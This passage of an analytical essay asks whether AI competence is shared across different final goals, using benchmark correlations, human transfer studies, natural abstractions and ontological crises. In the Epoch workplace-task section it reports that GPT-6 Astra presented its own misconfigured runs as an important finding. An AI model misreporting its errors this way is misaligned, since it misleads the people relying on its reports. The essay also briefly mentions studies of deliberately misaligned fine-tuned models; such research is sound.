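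Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that these figures depend on which models were tested. One benchmark covered models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank in the same order.

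In Zhu's analysis, release date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5 to about 60 percent. Zhu also cites Kearns (2026), who found that removing the effect of model size reduced the average correlation between tests on an older leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remained in both cases. Some of it may still reflect scale, since developers release large and small models at the same time and seldom publish their sizes.

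These corrections may also remove some of the shared competence itself. If a larger network learns more about the world and this improves its writing, math and coding together, the common improvement is shared competence. If newer models are better because their developers trained them separately on more skills, the improvement is not shared competence, but the scores would look much the same.

### "Deep" or "contingent"?

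In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* described these two possibilities as "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything.

In that analysis, the first component captured about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second, borderline component if they were good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

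Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a comparable effort in math, its models were not exceptional there. Similar differences between companies have persisted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering index, Fable led by 167 to 164.

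Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be an unusual task that developers had not trained for. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, but a new video game comes fairly close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its games of Slay the Spire at the hardest setting. It won 35 percent in the sequel, which came out in 2026 and about which models have less information. These results show that Astra's skill doesn't come only from having read about one particular game. They don't show that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The two games are also closely related, so transfer between them is much less demanding than transfer from coding to vision.

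### Uneven performance

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can exist even when all the models share a large weakness. If every model were bad at reading clocks, researchers would see this in the scores themselves but not in the correlations between them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar ones, so the test can measure consistency as well as ability. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and similar questions, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

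Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The questions don't represent easy tasks in general, though, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong.

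Performance at work is uneven too. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, with about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

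Hong found that in November, even the two models that led Epoch's benchmark index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee good work in a particular job. The October tasks were few and all came from one employer, so models might do better or worse elsewhere.

Uneven skills can greatly affect an agent's success at plans with many steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at each text-based step 99 percent of the time and at each visual step 80 percent of the time. It would complete a plan with ten text-based steps about 90 percent of the time, but one with ten visual steps only about 11 percent of the time. An agent with the goal of drafting contracts would then seem far more competent than one with the goal of sorting fruit, even if both used the same model.

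### What people can transfer

Among humans too, those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a general factor usually explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's performance. Most recent analyses of AI models find a larger share. Part of the gap may arise because people differ less from one another than a 2019 model differs from a 2025 one.

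Two skills can be correlated across people even if training one doesn't improve the other. Arm length and leg length are correlated, for example, but lengthening someone's arms wouldn't lengthen their legs. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the practiced ones near transfer, and improvement on very different tasks far transfer.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved on similar memory tasks, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved at reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on another activity. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, combined the results of earlier meta-analyses and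 reached a similar conclusion for several kinds of training. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, was close to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

Classic studies of chess suggest that skill at one task may not carry over to others. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could reconstruct a position after seeing it for only a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After seeing a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three placed only a few. The master had evidently learned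 thousands of patterns of pieces and did not have a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon tested only three people. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the results of many such experiments and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better, perhaps because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns. The advantage was still far smaller than with real positions.

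Broader training seems to have broader effects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by about one to five points. School covers many subjects over thousands of hours, so it resembles the general stage of training a language model more than it resembles a memory exercise. But schooling may improve many separate skills instead of one general ability, and Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty about AI.

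The human evidence counts against the idea that expertise is mostly general. A chess master who decides to become a surgeon can still read, plan and study, but has to learn surgery almost from the beginning. In the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g), such expertise belongs in s(g) unless many other goals also require it.

### Many tasks for one purpose

All this evidence is about tasks, which are different from final goals. One person can do many tasks for a single purpose, as when a hospital manager prepares a budget, hires nurses and negotiates with suppliers to help the patients. People can also do the same task for different purposes. Two accountants may do identical work, one because she loves orderly books and the other to pay for his children's education.

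A language model taking 12 benchmarks is more like the manager. As far as anyone can tell, its goal is always to do what the tester asked. Telling it to act as though it wanted paperclips wouldn't necessarily change this, because it might pursue paperclips only to follow the instruction. A high score on every benchmark is therefore evidence that one agent can do many things, but only indirect evidence about agents with different goals.

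The indirect evidence is still useful, because a final goal affects competence partly through the tasks it requires. In the table of four models, D is best for a goal that depends on writing and C for one that depends on coding, but both are much better than A or B for either goal. If real goals require a wide mixture of tasks, a model's strengths and weaknesses will partly cancel out, unless one weak skill is essential, as with the ten visual steps.

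### An experiment that varies only the goal

Researchers could vary only the final goal by training many copies of one model to pursue different ones, such as finding cures, making paperclips or restoring statues. The training would have to be equally long and similar in style for every goal. They would then need to check that each copy had adopted its goal, for example by seeing what it spent money on when it had no instructions and no evidence that it was being watched.

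Every copy would then do the same tasks, such as keeping accounts, negotiating prices and planning deliveries. Each success would earn the same amount of money, which would go toward that copy's goal. Several copies would share each goal, to show how much scores vary by chance. If copies with the same goal typically differed by 2 points, averages of 70 for the cure seekers and 55 for the paperclip makers would be a sign that the goal mattered, but averages of 70 and 69 would not.

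A general factor across different models suggests that abilities go together. In this experiment, the copies differ only in their goals, so a strong general factor linked to the goal would instead mean that some goals make an agent better at everything, which would count against the shared-competence claim. If the goal made no difference, the copies' scores would differ almost entirely by chance.

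Equal scores would be evidence that the copies are equally efficient at tasks that serve many different goals. To test whether they share the same competence, researchers could teach every copy the same false facts about shipping, then let each pursue its own goal from start to finish. If the copies relied on the same knowledge, the false facts should hurt the performance of every copy whose plan involved shipping.

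No published experiment appears to combine these controls. The humanoid robot experiment comes closest to varying only the goal, since one unchanged model pursued many different rewards, but all the rewards were for moving the same body. Studies that made models misaligned through fine-tuning changed their apparent aims more deeply, but mainly measured how their behavior changed. The training data for each new aim also taught different content, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, so a difference in ability afterward could come from that content instead of the aim.

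## Can an agent's goal be separated from how it understands the world?

An experiment that varies only the final goal assumes that researchers can change a model's goal without changing how it understands the world, and so does the shared-competence claim. In the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g), the shared knowledge K is the same for every goal, just as the roads at the junction led to the same places whichever one was rewarded.

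That example was simple because the agent already treated the workshop and the mine as separate places, so changing the goal only changed their payoffs. Real agents have to learn their concepts. If an agent's goal affects which concepts it learns, and its concepts affect which goals it can have, then K and s(g) are harder to tell apart.

### The obliqueness thesis

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on the obliqueness thesis, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2024. Taylor thinks learning and reflection change what agents want without making them all want the same things, because agents don't divide neatly into a part that believes and a part that wants. The thesis's name extends Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes. An oblique relationship is between an orthogonal one, in which goals don't depend on intelligence, and a "diagonal" one,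 in which all agents approach the same goals as they become more intelligent.

In theory, an ideal agent's understanding of the world is separate from its goal. The first is a probability for each state of the world, and the second is a utility, a number that measures how much it wants each outcome. But different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Suppose a street trader thinks the chance of rain is 25 percent. Umbrellas are worth 12 to her if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and ice cream is worth 6 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. On average, ice cream is worth 4.5 to her and umbrellas are worth 3, so ice cream is the better choice. A second trader thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. For him, ice cream is worth 3.6 on average and umbrellas are worth 2.4. Every option is worth four-fifths as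 much to him as to her, so they will always make the same choices.

An observer therefore can't work out both beliefs and goals from choices alone. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's probabilities only because they set the goals themselves. An observer could still use weather records to check which trader was right about the rain, but no records could settle which was right to care less about wet days. The difficulty of identifying their goals doesn't make either trader less competent.

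Taylor's argument about limited reasoners is more serious. Real agents can't calculate exact probabilities and utilities in a complicated world, so they have to use shortcuts, which may mix probabilities with utilities. Taylor's main example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and the prices serve as probabilities. If a designer added statements about how good outcomes are, the market would revise their prices along with the rest to make them more consistent. A designer could instead write the goal down and forbid any changes to it, but the agent would still have to interpret the words, and its interpretation could change as it learned.

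Some goals also fit an agent's existing concepts better than others. Suppose it takes a billion bits to describe an agent's knowledge and planner. A goal that uses concepts the agent already has might add 1,000 bits, and one that needs new concepts might add a million. If each extra bit halves the chance that a random process produces an agent, the second kind of agent is vastly rarer than the first, even though its description is only about 0.1 percent longer. Reusing concepts could therefore strongly affect which goals arise while barely affecting how well agents pursue them.

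Taylor also uses Yudkowsky's paperclip story against him. The story replaces an odd desire for paperclips with an odd belief that aliens will pay for them. People who held this belief would keep revising it as they learned more, including their idea of what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. If the desire works like the belief, it should change too.

### Why a worm can't want a job

The 2026 essay *Beliefs Are Chosen To Serve Goals*, which *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists as a related critique, argues that selection shapes goals and concepts together. It distinguishes the goal an observer might ascribe to a creature from the goals the creature represents. Evolution favors animals that spread their genes, but an animal doesn't need to think about genes. It wants food, safety and mates, and its model of the world lets it recognize them. A worm with 302 neurons can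 avoid heat and cold, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit entirely, because any agent is smaller than the world it lives in and some concepts will be too large for it.

One reader replied that strong orthogonality already allows for this, because the difficulty of forming the necessary concepts can count as part of the goal's difficulty. This is a good defense of strong orthogonality, but it doesn't help the shared-competence claim, because it includes that difficulty in s(g).

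People with different jobs develop different concepts. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay, gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators. To sail between two islands, they picture a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, but it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty understanding a map drawn from above. Still, both groups knew about islands, stars and boats, so the concepts they didn't share were a small part of what they knew.

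### Concepts that many minds might share

John Wentworth thinks that most useful concepts come from the world rather than from the mind that uses them. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in the 2021 essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts with the observation that only a little information about most systems matters far away from them. To predict what a tank of gas will do to the machine around it, an engineer needs its temperature, pressure and volume, not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and many other kinds of minds would learn approximately the same ones.

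Wentworth accepts that an alien indifferent to everything on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, so that a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, rather than having a slightly different one. An agent's goal would then determine which of these shared concepts it has. One objection is that an agent without room for a full summary must leave something out, and what it can leave out depends on its goal, as with the factory that could track either the weather or a valve.

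Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two well-separated regions of a gas. They may explain what they see with different hidden quantities, but each quantity must account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can be certain that her quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone.

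Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it from either portion, and once you know it, examining one portion tells you almost nothing more about the other. The theorem holds because anything that each portion reveals by itself is common to both, so Bob's quantity must contain it. And since Bob might use the complete state of either portion as his hidden quantity, his is guaranteed to contain Alice's only if hers can be calculated from each portion.

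A goal of keeping the gas at 20 degrees would therefore survive a change of theory, provided the old and new theories agree about the two portions, even if they disagree about other things. A goal of keeping one particular molecule in the left half of the tank isn't guaranteed to survive, because that molecule's position can't be inferred from the rest of the gas. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the agents may have to work hard to find it.

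### Do trained models represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. The paper compares models' representations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes from a picture or a sentence.

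Researchers gave about 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then found the ten items that each model placed closest to a given item. Their main measure was the average share of these neighbors that the two models had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

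Huh and colleagues explain this convergence partly by the number of tasks. Far fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one, so models that can do a thousand have less room to differ. By the same reasoning, narrow systems may not converge. A program that predicts how proteins fold and one that keeps a car in its lane might have little in common.

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models can look more alike by chance. Their representations contain more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions and pictures no longer matched,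 and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with the language model's ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models therefore agree more on which things are close to each other, but there is much less evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend, so whether models converge on the overall arrangement is still an open question. They also find that a model's training procedure and objective affect which kinds of agreement appear reliably between separate training runs.

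Models that represent a question similarly may still answer it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state began to show whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. Except in mathematics, models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved.

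These scores may be inflated, because Usama and Chang mainly used linear CKA, which can overstate the similarity of large representations. Untrained models even scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high score is not good evidence of shared learning. Inflation is less likely to explain the fall in scores between early and later layers, because the models and problems were the same. The fall suggests that models are more alike in how they take in a problem than in how they solve it, and an agent's competence depends on both.

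None of these experiments varied the model's final goal. The models also learned from data that people had recorded, and *An Ontology of Representations*, a 2026 critique, argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. An agent that learned from different sensors might form different concepts. Models that predict the results of actions matter most for planning, but there is little evidence yet on whether they converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this question as largely unexplored.

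### Paperclips in a world of fields

Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips, which it recognizes as pieces of bent wire that hold paper together. It then learns so much physics that its best model describes the world only as fields, which are quantities that have a value at every point in space. Wire and paper are no longer basic objects in its model, so it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

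de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. (An agent's ontology is its account of what exists.) He proposes finding a map from each state in the new model to the states it most resembles in the old one. The agent scores a new state by looking up the old states and using their scores. A computer searches for the map that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible.

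De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His method matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the goal carries over unchanged. It matches the middle position about equally to the second and third old positions. If the agent had wanted to be anywhere in the left half, the middle would therefore be worth about 0.5, a compromise that the original goal did not require. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models.

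The paperclip maker can translate in stages. Certain stable patterns in the fields are iron and carbon atoms, certain arrangements of those atoms are steel wire, and wire of a certain shape and stiffness is a paperclip. An agent that wants cures also needs the early stages, but then has to continue through cells and organs to illness, which is much harder to define than a paperclip. Any agent that uses the new physics to build a furnace or a microscope has to know how fields make up steel and glass, so all but the last stage of the translation belongs in K rather than s(g).

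The agent can keep its old model for counting paperclips even after it adopts new physics, just as an engineer can use quantum theory to design an alloy and a ruler to check the wire. It therefore doesn't have to repeat the full translation for every clip, which would be impractical because a one-gram clip contains about 10²² atoms. If revising the last stage takes half a week each time physics changes, ten revolutions in physics would raise the total in the earlier example from 100 weeks to 105.

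Learning can also reveal choices that the original goal doesn't settle. The agent might learn to make a loop of a few thousand atoms that grips a sheet one atom thick. If that counts as a paperclip, a ton of steel will yield vastly more of them. Two equally capable agents could disagree about whether it counts, and so make different things. Taylor's thesis is convincing here because greater knowledge has changed what the agents pursue without making either worse at pursuing it.

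Sometimes no translation exists. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. An agent whose final goal was to bottle as much phlogiston as possible would learn that there is none. It could look for the nearest real equivalent, such as air without oxygen, or conclude that every plan is equally worthless. More intelligence would not help it achieve the original goal.

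### Which goals pay for unusual concepts?

A goal can change greatly while the agent becomes more competent. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* notes that a human urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This is evidence that goals don't stay fixed, but the people who made the map were far better at exploring than their ancestors. How much a goal affects an agent's efficiency depends on how many concepts it requires that other goals don't.

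Nobody has counted the concepts that different goals require, but goals that sound bizarre often need very few that other goals don't. Goals about paperclips, grains of sand, or shelves whose weight is a prime number of kilograms all combine ordinary concepts in unusual ways.

Another participant in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks that a tree is a more plausible natural abstraction than justice, because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. An agent would have to learn the details of those ideas from people, and few other goals would require it to know them so exactly. If that is right, an agent that wanted a just society would have to learn more concepts specific to its goal than one that wanted paperclips.
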